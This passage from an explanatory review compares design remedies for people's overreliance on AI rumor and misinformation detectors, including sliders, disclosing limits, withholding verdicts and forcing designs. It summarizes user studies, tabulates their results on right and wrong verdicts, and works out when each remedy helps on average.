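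Within the slider group, people who moved the sliders scored no better than those who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trying the sliders on the first claim may have taught people to question the system later. The share of people who used the sliders fell from 79% on the first claim to about 45% on the last three, so ordinary readers might soon stop using them.

Users can also adjust the sliders until the detector's output matches what they already believe. A resident who distrusts the Eastbrook utility could lower the reputation of every source that quotes it until the detector rated the warning as true. Nguyen and colleagues recognize this danger and add that rival groups could manipulate a shared system in the same way. A safer version might let readers correct how the system classified a headline but not change the source's reputation.

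### Telling people about the system's limits

Developers could also warn people about a detector's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK and an AI that assesses images of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Each participant read one of five introductions to the AI. The most candid one showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

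Everyone then reviewed 15 predictions and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted each one and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Compared with an introduction without example predictions, the candid introduction significantly affected how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance on three of the six measures.

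On average, the specific predictions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, while the introductions explained another 3%. Trust didn't become better matched to performance over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues didn't ask people to accept or reject the predictions, so the study can't show whether disclosing limits reduces overreliance.

A general disclaimer takes less effort to write and read. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested one that began "Remember to verify this information", as well as highlighting the words the language model was uncertain about and giving guidance without directly stating the answer. People answered law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first on their own and then with the AI's advice. According to Palod and colleagues, these interventions reduced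 overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, so people may have followed the advice less often whether it was right or wrong.

Neither study used news. In Seo and colleagues' experiment with news stories, describing the system as reliable helped people distinguish real stories from fake ones, but the system's warnings were never wrong. For a rumor detector, a useful disclosure would probably be more specific than "this system can make mistakes", such as "this system has been right about half the time on rumors less than a day old". Readers could then apply this caution to the Eastbrook post without distrusting every verdict equally.

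### Leaving the verdict to the reader

If wrong verdicts do most of the harm, a system could help people examine a claim without giving a verdict. *Keep talking and nobody decides* (Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The 99 participants judged whether social media posts contained misinformation, using each chatbot for five posts. One chatbot opened with a verdict, for example that the post probably contained misinformation. The other said only that there were many opinions and pieces of information about the post, and offered to help.

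People judged 82% of the posts correctly when the chatbot gave a verdict and 76% when it didn't. They also sent slightly fewer messages per post when it gave one, 1.14 compared with 1.29. Both differences were statistically significant. Leaving out the verdict didn't significantly change how much people trusted the system.

The researchers didn't report results separately for right and wrong verdicts. If the opening verdicts were mostly right, people could have gained the six points just by following them. The comparison is also narrow, because the chatbots differed only in their opening message. Someone using the second chatbot could presumably ask for a verdict, and someone who didn't think to ask for evidence might get no help.

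A system could instead do part of the work and leave the rest to the user. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Complete solutions may work better because they give people more steps to check. For Eastbrook, a system that reports when and where the utility took its samples would help readers more than one that just encourages them to think for themselves.

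### How the remedies compare

The table includes Si and colleagues' comparison of source passages with explanations, which measured time directly. Effect sizes are not comparable across rows because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

| Remedy and study | What the reader sees | When the verdict is right | When the verdict is wrong | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty explanation (*Show me the evidence*) | Reasons for the certainty score, with evidence available | Used 71%, compared with 73% without an explanation | Used 32%, compared with 36% | Not compared |
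| Passages instead of an explanation (Si and colleagues) | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% judged correctly, compared with 87% | 54% judged correctly, compared with 35% | 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 |
| Two-sided arguments (Palod and colleagues) | A case for and against the answer | Accepted 68%, compared with 74% for a one-sided argument | Accepted 47%, compared with 58% | Not compared |
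| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | The suggestion after a decision, a click or a wait | About 67% judged correctly, compared with 72% | Followed 48%, compared with 64% | 30 seconds more per question in one version |
| Sliders (Nguyen and colleagues) | Estimates that the reader can change | Similar typical scores, but some people did worse | Higher average scores where the system was less accurate | Not compared |
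| Disclosing limits (Ventura and colleagues) | A warning and examples before starting | Only trust ratings | Only trust ratings | A longer introduction |
| No opening verdict (Mortaga and colleagues) | An offer to help | Not reported separately; 76% correct overall, compared with 82% | Not reported separately | 1.29 messages per post, compared with 1.14 |

The remedies with the clearest benefits on wrong verdicts also had a cost on right ones, so the kind of threshold calculated from Si and colleagues' results applies here too. If a remedy raises people's accuracy on wrong verdicts by $g$ points and lowers it on right verdicts by $c$ points, it helps on average only when the share of right verdicts is below

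$$\frac{g}{g+c}$$

The threshold is 11/(11 + 6), or about 65%, for two-sided arguments compared with one-sided ones. It is 19/(19 + 5), or about 79%, for the forcing designs, because people's accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong. These thresholds are rough, and they assume that people would treat rumors as they treated exam problems and meals.

A remedy for overreliance may be worthwhile even with a more accurate detector if accepting a wrong verdict does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose a detector is right about 950 of 1,000 rumors. At the rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, a reader shown two-sided instead of one-sided arguments would accept about six fewer wrong verdicts but reject about 60 more right ones. For two-sided arguments to be worthwhile, accepting a wrong verdict would have to be roughly ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That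 could be true of a rumor about contaminated water, but probably not of one about a footballer's next club.

These remedies would burden readers less if a system used them only where they were likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing designs for a small fraction of cases, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is. A rumor detector could also prompt readers to open the evidence before it shows a verdict on an event newer than its training data. But a rule based on uncertainty would miss the detector's confident mistakes. If every training post containing "tap water" was false, the detector could give its verdict on the Eastbrook warning with high confidence, and the reader would get no extra prompt to check it.
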